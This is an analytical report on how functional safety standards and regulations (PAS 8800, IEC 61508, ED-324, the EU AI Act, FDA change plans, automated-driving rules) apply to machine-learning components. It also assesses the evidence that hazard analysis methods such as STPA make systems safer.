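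ISO gives data their own life cycle, with stages for safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the safety analysis, developers look for gaps in the data, work out their causes, and determine whether each gap could lead the model to break a safety requirement. They must also identify the safety-related properties the data must have. Hawkins uses relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, the same four as in AMLAS. He also states requirements for the model's performance and robustness.

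Verification is closer to conventional software practice. Every test of an AI component needs a pass/fail criterion, and developers choose test cases with methods from ISO 26262, such as testing boundary values and guessing likely errors. Salay and colleagues had found that techniques of this kind work regardless of how the component is implemented.

The results go into an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that covers the AI system. The argument states its context, links each claim to evidence, and combines numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. Once the vehicle is on the road, developers must periodically re-evaluate the argument using field data. A retrained model needs new validation and approval before it goes back into vehicles.

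### A stop sign, from vehicle to evidence

Hawkins follows one function through this process, a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images for a self-driving vehicle in the UK. Here is the chain for stop signs in shortened form:

| Level | Requirement or evidence |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI system | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres. Limit false detections. Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. |
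| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and keep it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Data | Use images like those from the vehicle's own camera, only UK signs, boxes around the whole sign, equal numbers of every sign, and every viable combination of conditions |
| Evidence | An independent verification data set, and tests with increasing haze |

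The order of work is clear, and a developer could copy it. The links between the levels are weaker.

The first link converts missed signs per 1,000 miles into a percentage of images. Hawkins explains that the system sees each sign many times and that the architect can specify how many detections the vehicle needs, but the requirement doesn't include this number. A detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every image they appear in, and always misses the other one, could still meet the 95% limit. A vehicle that passes 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then drive through two or three of them. The permitted number of misses is not given, but it is presumably lower.

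Hawkins notes that the 80-metre distance also depends on assumptions about maximum speed and worst-case braking, but does not give them. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop from 60 mph. Even if it reacts instantly, it can stop within 80 metres only from about 49 mph or less. The requirement should state these assumptions, because otherwise another team could reuse the detector in a faster vehicle.

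The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that at least 99% of images without a stop sign must be free of false detections. At ten images a second, that would permit up to 360 false detections an hour, so other parts of the vehicle would have to filter them out. But the sentence could also be read as forbidding only a false detection rate above 99%, which would permit false detections in up to 99% of these images.

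#### One number for three requirements

Hawkins combines the three system requirements into mean average precision, a common measure for object detectors. *Precision* is the share of reported signs that are real, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Raising one usually lowers the other. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, and mean average precision is usually the mean of these averages across object classes.

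A detector that never reports a false sign, finds 90% of real ones and can't find the rest at any setting has an average precision of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. It meets the model requirement but fails the system requirement of 95%. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold against all three system requirements, but they couldn't justify 0.90 against the 95% requirement without setting a separate minimum for recall.

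Position has a similar problem, because the measure counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough in the image, while the system requirement is in metres. With the camera assumed earlier for AMLAS, which has a 45-degree view and 752 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 8.5 pixels wide at 80 metres. A box one pixel too wide and too tall still has an overlap of 80%, which most tests would accept. But if the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign about 8 metres too close, which is seven times the limit. A map or a second sensor could correct the distance, but would then need a requirement too.

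Hawkins proposes connecting the two measures by showing that any box that fails the model's limit also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But the developer needs to show the reverse, that any box that misplaces a sign by more than 1.2 metres also fails the model's limit. Otherwise, a model could pass while the vehicle exceeds its limit.

#### Data and fog

The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign from German roads. The developers remove signs that do not exist in the UK, which satisfies the requirement to use only UK signs. The data still do not meet the requirement for equal numbers of every UK sign, because they include no signs found only in the UK. The developers also merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data.

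The list of conditions has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 for 43 kinds of sign, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible, such as strong glare in dense fog, but even if only half were possible, there would be little more than one image for each. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, with random checks of the AI's output. The verification data also contain altered images where real ones are unavailable. If both sets use the same generator, a detector may learn to handle artificial rain and pass the test without being any better in real rain.

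People outside the development team create the verification set, adding extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The published results are narrower, showing that the chosen model's mean average precision stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, but not whether 0.5 corresponds to "medium" or "high" fog in the requirement. Hawkins also wants the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but gives no figures for human drivers.

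He suggests that results like these could lead to a limit on how much fog the vehicle may drive in, which is how the reporting step should work. He says the example covers only one pass through the process and not every requirement in PAS 8800. The example is a useful template, but he goes too far in calling the resulting assurance argument "compelling". A reviewer should reject that argument until the developer has repaired the links between vehicle, system and model.

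### Sorting AI by use and by how well standards fit

The joint technical report quoted above, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers all industries and starts from IEC 61508. It considers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It classifies an AI technology in two ways. The first is its usage level:

| Level | Role of the AI |
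|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety function while the system runs |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety function |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two |

Levels A and B each have two sub-levels, depending on whether the AI can lead to automatic decisions.

The second is a class, which depends on how far existing functional safety standards can cover the technology. Class I technology meets the standards as they are. A simple model of a well-understood physical relationship might qualify, since engineers can check it against the science. Class II technology doesn't fully meet the standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For class III, no such set of methods is known.

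A factory robot shows why both are necessary. Suppose a neural network moves the arm, and a laser scanner with ordinary software cuts the power when anyone comes near. The network is at level C or D, and existing standards cover the scanner. If the company replaces the scanner with a camera and a trained person detector, the arm's network stays the same, but people now depend on the detector to stop the arm. The detector is at level A and probably in class II at best.

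When developers cannot show directly that a technology meets existing standards, ISO/IEC recommends considering it in three stages, which are acquiring data, learning from them, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter for their application and set acceptance criteria for them. Possible safeguards include a supervising function that keeps the system within fixed limits, and redundant components that work in different ways. ISO/IEC also warns that a model that keeps learning in use gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

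The technical report only provides information. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the record of Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes the requirements as a supplement to existing functional safety standards.

A 2025 draft of Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508, on BSI's website, also uses the classes. Under this draft, the standard applies on its own to class I software, but to class II software only together with TS 22440. The clause leaves out class III, although the draft allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software. The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear, because BSI gives a sentence that names all three classes without explaining whether the requirements apply to classes II and III.

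### Where the documents stand in December 2026

Most of these documents are under revision. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the record for the new Part 1 of IEC 61508, describes an edition that clarifies the position of AI but refers readers elsewhere for guidance. The latest steps are:

| Document | Current edition | Latest step |
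|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 | IEC closed the final vote on the third edition of Part 1 on 13 November 2026. |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | ISO closed comments on a working draft of the third edition's Part 1 on 3 March 2026. |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | ISO began studying a working draft of the next edition on 3 July 2026. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | ISO registered a project for a full international standard on 7 October 2026. |
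| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | ISO/IEC published it on 8 January 2024. |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | None listed | ISO/IEC closed the vote on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. |

*Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508. If the final text keeps the draft's wording and TS 22440 comes out later than the new edition, developers of class II software will have to follow TS 22440 before it is available.

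The committee behind PAS 8800 seems to have dropped the "PAS" label and continued the work as a full international standard. The Serbian standards institute lists a proposed Part 2 of the PAS, on general requirements, at stage 00.98 (ISO's code for "Proposal for new project abandoned") on 16 March 2026. But ISO had already received a proposal on 3 March for ISO 8800-2, a full international standard with the same subtitle. It registered that project on 7 October, together with ISO 8800-1 on definitions and concepts. ISO 21448 also went from a PAS in 2019 to a full standard in 2022. Until the new series is ready, the 2024 edition of PAS 8800 remains available, with the status "to be revised".

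### Should a standard say how much evidence is enough?

A common complaint is that these documents set goals without specifying how much evidence is enough to meet them. Although PAS 8800 has sections on numerical targets and on choosing metrics and thresholds, the requirements that Hawkins restates call for "sufficient measures", for refined requirements that are "reasonable", and for tests that "adequately verify" them. One company could test a detector on 1,000 signs, another could test the same detector on 100,000, and both could claim to comply.

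This vagueness results partly from the change that Salay and colleagues proposed. A rule about variable names is easy to check, even if it achieves little, but when a requirement states only a purpose, the assessor has to decide whether the developer has achieved it. A small assessment company may find it hard to refuse a large carmaker without a number to cite.

The usual reply is that fixed numerical thresholds would be premature. As with UL 4600, no single threshold would suit every vehicle. A committee that chose one now would probably base it on current detectors, and developers might then stop once they met it, even where they could do better.

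Strict numerical limits can also be impossible to demonstrate. A tester needs about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a function meets the SIL 3 limit, by the same calculation as for missed pedestrians. That is about 3,400 years for one machine, or four months for 10,000 machines, and a retrained model would need a new test.

But leaving numbers out does not stop developers from using arbitrary ones. They could easily adopt the 95% and 0.90 in the BSI example, as SMIRK adopted the 93% in AMLAS, and the BSI figures would carry more authority because a standards body published them.

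The reply is convincing about the thresholds themselves but much less convincing about how developers justify and report them. A standard could require a stated confidence level, a count of independent cases (signs, not images), separate results for each condition, and a calculation that derives the limit on the model from the tolerable risk. These rules don't depend on the type of vehicle, and they would have exposed several of the gaps in the stop-sign example.

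ISO may be moving in this direction. On 2 June 2026, its road vehicle committee began work on two technical reports, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and one on applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Technical reports can contain guidance for developers on how to measure safety but cannot require them to measure it.

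## Which of these requirements are legally binding, and who checks them?

Ignoring ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 is not in itself illegal, because a standards body can't punish anyone. A standard gains force when someone who can punish developers relies on it.

Sometimes a law cites the standard directly. Since 2 February 2026, the US rules on manufacturing medical devices have incorporated ISO 13485, a quality management standard, so a manufacturer that doesn't follow it breaks federal rules.

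More often, the law sets a goal and a regulator accepts a standard as one way to meet it, called a means of compliance. *ED Decision 2026/003/R* (2026), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), does this for smaller aeroplanes. EASA reviewed updated standards from ASTM International and added suitable ones to its list of acceptable means of compliance. A manufacturer may use another method but must convince EASA that it works equally well.

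A buyer can also write a standard into a contract, which is how MIL-STD-882E binds suppliers to the US military. A court can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No law required radios and few owners supplied them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

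Under the EU's new product liability law, a court presumes that a product was defective if an injured person shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The law covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Aviation: the hazard sets the level

Aircraft designers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each function failed. The worst effect sets a *development assurance level*:

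| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | No figure |
| None | E | No figure |

The probabilities apply to the failure of the function, not to its software. For software, a higher level means more checking. DO-178C, the software standard that US and European regulators both accept, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

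The same network can therefore need different levels depending on how it is used. If an autopilot lands the aircraft using only the runway detector described earlier, a wrong position could kill everyone on board, so the detector needs level A. If the detector only highlights a runway that the pilots can already see, level C or D may be enough.

#### Why learned software does not fit

DO-178C relies on tracing code to requirements and measuring code coverage, which, as described earlier, reveal little about a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, raise the same objections for aircraft in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They add that moving a network from the powerful computers used for training to the much smaller ones on the aircraft can subtly change its behaviour.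 For example, if developers round the weights to save memory, the network on the aircraft is no longer quite the same as the one they tested.

#### What EASA proposes

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

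EASA (2026) expects evidence that includes requirements, robustness tests, controls on how developers select and label data, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It also expects a realistic role for the people involved, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA's earlier concept papers are more specific. Bezzecchi and colleagues list objectives such as showing that moving the model to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade it, and giving a numerical bound on how much worse it could perform on new data.

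The concept papers are guidance, not law. On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and more automated systems, and it took comments until 12 August. Until binding rules exist, EASA sets special conditions for each application.

EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B. It also won't lower the level of a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system. This is stricter than the military scheme described earlier, where an independent lock on a delivery robot's package could move the network to a less demanding category.

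#### The joint standard

The aviation industry's answer is ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that the European body EUROCAE and the US body SAE International are writing together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft with the following limits:

- Developers must train the model on labelled examples before it enters service, and it may not learn afterwards.
- They must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the result is above level C.
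- The first issue leaves out information security and human factors.

Within those limits, developers would write requirements for the learned component, manage its data, train and verify the model, and then show that it performs as well once installed. DO-178C would still apply to the software that runs the model.

The calculation used earlier for missed pedestrians supports the limit at level C. At that level, testers would need about 300,000 flight hours without a dangerous error, which a large fleet could collect in shadow mode. At level A, they would need 3 billion. Engineers avoid this problem with conventional software because they can argue from its requirements and code, but the argument for a trained network depends much more on the measured error rate.

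The slides also state that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That goes too far, because SMIRK, the emergency braking system described earlier, met its performance limits in a scenario where the car still hit a running pedestrian. The hazard assessment has to establish that the thresholds are right.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different objection from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which finds the draft too concerned with how developers work and not enough with the model they produce. The FAA wants measured properties of the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Both kinds of evidence seem necessary. A good test result is unreliable if the test images leaked into training, and only records of the process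 can rule that out.

The working group had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October its EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Publication alone will not make the standard binding. Each regulator has to accept it first, the FAA through an advisory circular and EASA through its acceptable means of compliance.

The FAA and Collins Aerospace have already agreed on how to approve one learned function without the standard. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and deliberately chose a level D function. It submitted a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the two sides then recorded the method of compliance in an "issue paper". This is a useful precedent for advice that a pilot can ignore, but it offers little guidance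 on approving a detector used to land the aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify uses such as collision avoidance.

### The EU AI Act's duty to manage risk

The AI Act covers all industries, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to run a documented risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes its starting point, identifying "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider then has to:

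1. Estimate the risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
2. Add any risks that appear in data from systems already in use.
3. Remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, control those that remain, and give users the information and training they need.
4. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

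The last step makes the numerical requirements described earlier a legal matter. A provider can't choose a permitted miss rate after seeing the test results. But Article 9 doesn't specify how to derive the threshold from the risk, so a provider that used SMIRK's 93% could claim to comply.

#### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, postponed these duties. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028.

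The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI function that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure endangers nobody. In a lift, a model that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would probably be exempt, while one that keeps the doors open for a person would not. The manufacturer can't make this distinction reliably without some hazard analysis, which might show, for example, that the demand model can also endanger passengers by sending the lift to a floor that is on fire.

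Products already on sale have a further exemption. Cooley explains that if a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays materially unchanged. The exemption could discourage a manufacturer from retraining a weak detector, because the improved version might have to meet every requirement.

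#### Which standards are finished?

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard against the Act and, if it approves, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority that disputes this has to show why complying with the standard wasn't enough.

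The standards are late, and their deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the European Union. Of three important ones, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, is finished. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and enters into force on 14 October. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a company can follow it without knowing how many pedestrians its detector misses.

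CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also called prEN 18228, is the most important standard for Article 9. The two bodies sent the draft to their members for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, went out for comment the same month, and its publication is listed for 12 January 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft with enough support at the comment stage can skip the final vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that they will then address the comments in the next version. They might therefore publish the risk management standard with a serious gap that a reviewer had already found. The delay to December 2027 leaves time to avoid this, and it would be sensible to use that time.

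### Machines with learned safety functions

The AI Act used to apply to machinery alongside the EU's machinery law. Cooley explains that the 2026 amendment removed most of this overlap by moving machinery to the part of the Act for products governed mainly by sector rules. Aircraft and cars were already in that part. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules.

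The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, well before the AI Act's high-risk duties. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a notified body must assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer follows every available standard. A notified body is an independent assessor approved by a national government.

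The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes in ways its designers intended. The machine must also stay within its defined task and range of movement, and record data on its safety-related decisions. For example, a factory robot that uses a camera to detect people would need a fixed limit on where its arm can move, regardless of the detector's output.

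Manufacturers could argue about the word "self-evolving", which clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory. But one that was trained once and then frozen no longer evolves. If the rule excludes frozen models, a manufacturer could avoid outside review of most learned safety functions now in use. That would be poor safety policy, because a frozen detector can also miss a worker in dark overalls. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body early instead of relying on the narrow reading.

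The assessors will have little to measure these functions against. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, reports that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements, but the risk management standard, which would help most, is still in draft.

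### Medical devices and planned updates

Manufacturers of medical devices usually manage risk with ISO 14971, which US and European regulators know well. Under this standard, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk, check that the measures work, and keep monitoring the device after release. The final vote on guidance for applying the standard to machine learning ended on 20 November 2025 (ISO, 2025).

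In the US, the manufacturer of a device that carries more than minimal risk usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. That suits a pump better than a model that its developer wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

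- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model for a new make of scanner.
- A protocol for making and testing them, covering the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the way the update reaches hospitals.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other.

If a retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. A model that fails stays out of use, and any change outside the plan may need new permission.

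The pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose a plan for a cancer detector requires 95% confidence that the model finds at least 90% of cancers. A retrained model that finds 93 out of 100 fails, because its true rate could be as low as about 86%. If it finds 930 out of 1,000, the lower limit is about 91% and it passes. A plan that set only "at least 90%", without a number of cases, would pass both results.

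The plan fits well with the traceability described earlier, because the manufacturer must decide before retraining which tests to repeat. But it covers only the changes and risks that someone foresaw. A model might pass its tests on new scanners and still do worse for a group of patients if the protocol doesn't require separate results for that group.

In Europe, a notified body reviews most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's medical device coordination group, explains when the AI Act also applies to this software. Much like the American approach, the Act does not require a new assessment when a system that keeps learning after sale changes in ways the provider set out in advance in its technical documentation.

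### Automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, and it is unusually specific about hazard analysis. The manufacturer must show its analysis of the whole vehicle and of the system, working from hazards down to the design and from the design up to hazards. For the system, it may use FMEA, fault trees and STPA, or something similar. The authority also audits how the manufacturer manages safety, including how it finds and handles risks during development and after sale. The regulation binds only the countries that apply it, and the US is not one of them. The UN's vehicle forum has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, built around a safety case, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026.

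The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, originally for small production runs. They combine an assessment of the safety concept with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in use.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

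US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. These standards cover features such as brakes and airbags, but do not require a safety case for driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Some states, including California, also require a permit for driverless cars.

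In October 2023, for example, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was the fallback meant to reduce the risk, but it became the unsafe control action because the taxi didn't register that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

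### Approval before sale or the company's own word?

The regimes differ most in who examines the evidence before anyone is exposed to the risk:

| Regime | Who checks before use | What they see | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne software | Aviation authority, partly through approved company staff | Hazard assessment, development plans and test evidence | No approval, or later an order to repair or ground aircraft |
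| AI Act, stand-alone systems | Usually the provider itself | Technical documentation, which authorities can demand afterwards | Withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Learned safety functions in EU machinery | Notified body | Technical file, with the risk assessment and test results | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
| US medical devices | FDA, for devices that need permission | Test results, risk analysis and any change plan | Permission refused, or later a recall |
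| Automated driving under UN and EU rules | Vehicle approval authority and its test organisation | Safety concept, hazard analysis, audit findings and tests | Approval refused or withdrawn |
| Automated driving in Great Britain | Government | Evidence that the vehicle meets the self-driving test | Authorisation refused, suspended or withdrawn, and penalties |
| Automated driving under US federal rules | Manufacturer | Crash reports and anything the regulator asks for later | Recall and civil penalties |

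When a product needs approval before sale, an outside reviewer can ask for a missing test while it is still cheap to run. The company also has a reason to write the hazard analysis properly, because someone will read it. With self-declaration, people outside the company might not read the analysis until they investigate an accident. This is a serious drawback where failures are rare and severe, because the regulator may learn about them only after people have died.

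But an approval is only as reliable as the hazard analysis behind it. Boeing's hazard assessment for the 737 MAX rated an unintended activation of its MCAS flight control software as "major" in normal flight, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The FAA approved the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. "Major" is also the highest severity that ED-324 covers, so a developer who rates a hazard one level too low could bring in a learned component that the standard is meant to exclude. Reviewers should therefore spend as much effort on the severity rating as on the test results.

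Self-declaration is easier to justify when mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, or when no assessor yet knows more about the technology than the developer. It is also faster, which matters when an update fixes a known danger. For a component that could kill someone and will be retrained often, the FDA's approach seems the most promising of those above. The agency approves the tests and pass marks once, and the developer can then improve the model without waiting for another approval, as long as it keeps the results for inspectors to check.

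## How good is the evidence that these methods make systems safer?

Regulators who ask for a hazard analysis assume that doing one makes a system safer. That assumption combines three claims:

- The analysis finds hazards and causes that other methods miss.
- It produces better requirements.
- Systems built to those requirements have fewer accidents.

Most of the research concerns the first claim and compares STPA with FMEA, fault trees and similar methods. Few of these comparisons include a learned component.

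### A blind test on a nuclear plant

The best-known test comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US power companies. In his slides, Thomas describes it as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify an accident that had already happened. The accident involved a high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a nuclear reactor that is losing coolant.

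Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in some comparisons where the analysts had not been told about an accident, only STPA found its cause. They are presumably referring to this study. Its design is good because the analysts could not work backwards from a known answer, whereas Thomas could with the Mars Polar Lander.

But one accident is a small sample. Suppose six equally good teams each have a 30% chance of finding it, whatever method they use. Exactly one team will succeed about 30% of the time (6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵), and its method will look uniquely effective. The chance that the only successful team is the one using a particular method, named in advance, is about 5%. The result therefore counts in STPA's favour, but we can't tell from it whether the method or the team made the difference.

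The study's independence is also unclear. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) cites EPRI's 2013 report as research independent of STPA's developers, but Thomas's slides list the study among the applications of his own formal version of STPA. Both could be true if EPRI ran the study and the developers helped with the STPA part.

EPRI's own conclusion was more modest. According to a meeting record from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), EPRI compared six approaches and found that none was sufficient on its own. Engineers had to combine several, mainly STPA, two forms of FMEA, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forward through each safety barrier. This fits poorly with the *STPA Primer*'s claim that the causes STPA finds are "a superset of those identified by other techniques". If that were always true, engineers would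 need the other methods only for purposes other than finding causes, such as calculating probabilities.

### Other comparisons

In the clearest controlled experiment, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced significantly more distinct software safety requirements but took the students longer. At least for beginners, this result counts against Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA needs less time than the older methods.

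The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, although a real difference could easily be missed in groups this small. The main score also favoured STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements for software, while FMEA and fault trees were designed mainly for hardware. Counting gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that would prevent a crash. The two researchers had a connection to STPA too, since they published a method based on it with Leveson in the same year.

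Other reports give more striking results but have weaker designs. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier study in which Leveson's own group compared STPA with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Using STPA, the group found hazards that the standard process had left out, mostly in software, human behaviour and operations. According to a 2006 account cited by Kim, two people spent three months applying STPA to a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. They found so many flaws that the military delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for a Finnish research centre, also reports that in some systems STPA revealed faults that older methods had missed.

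In the missile defence case, STPA had the advantage of being the second analysis, so a fair comparison would also have two other people spend three months on a fault tree analysis.

Thomas's study at the NRC has a related problem. He ran seminars and workshops for 59 staff and randomly assigned those in the workshops to groups of two to eight. The groups analysed two real nuclear systems without knowing that each contained flaws professional teams had overlooked. Thomas reports that every group found real flaws.

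This shows that people with limited training can use STPA productively, but not that STPA is better than the older methods, because Thomas had chosen systems on which the older methods had already failed. Suppose two methods each find 70% of all flaws, independently of each other. If a researcher picks 100 flaws that the first method missed, the second will find about 70 and the first none. Picking flaws that the second method missed would reverse the result. No group at the NRC tried FMEA or a fault tree under the same conditions.

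Some of STPA's advantage may come from its prompts rather than from treating accidents as failures of control. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position during a breast X-ray. It used STPA together with SHARD, an older method in which analysts consider whether each service could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from someone misreading the state of the system, while every part was working. Both methods prompt analysts to consider timing, so such findings are not surprising. An FMEA with the same prompts might find some of these hazards too.

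### Would two teams find the same things?

A regulator can't rely on an analysis if its results depend heavily on who does it. Thomas found that teams of about four or more people produced the most consistent results, and concludes that a small team with varied backgrounds can be consistent. He doesn't give a measure of agreement, such as the share of flaws that two groups both found. The groups could also ask the same expert facilitator about the process, which may have made their results more alike.

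The NRC staff were positive about STPA overall but had doubts about relying on it. They were mainly concerned about cases where a safety system has no differently designed backup and its developer claims that STPA has identified every significant hazard. The staff said they lacked criteria for judging the results of an analysis or the competence of the people who did it. They also did not know enough about which factors affect the quality of an analysis.

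They suggested several ways to deal with this:

- The regulator could carry out its own hazard analysis and compare the two.
- Analysts could need a qualification, with the licensing of reactor operators as a model.
- Reviewers could check that each requirement is unambiguous and that different people would verify it in the same way.
- Staff could first gain experience on a real project with an expert's help.

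After the workshops, according to the NRC, staff recommended a case study on a system the agency might have to review, such as one that shuts down a reactor.

A second analysis can also give a rough estimate of how many causes both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, and software engineers to estimate undiscovered bugs. Suppose one team finds 40 causes, another finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all causes, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. Together the teams found 65, so about 15 are still missing.

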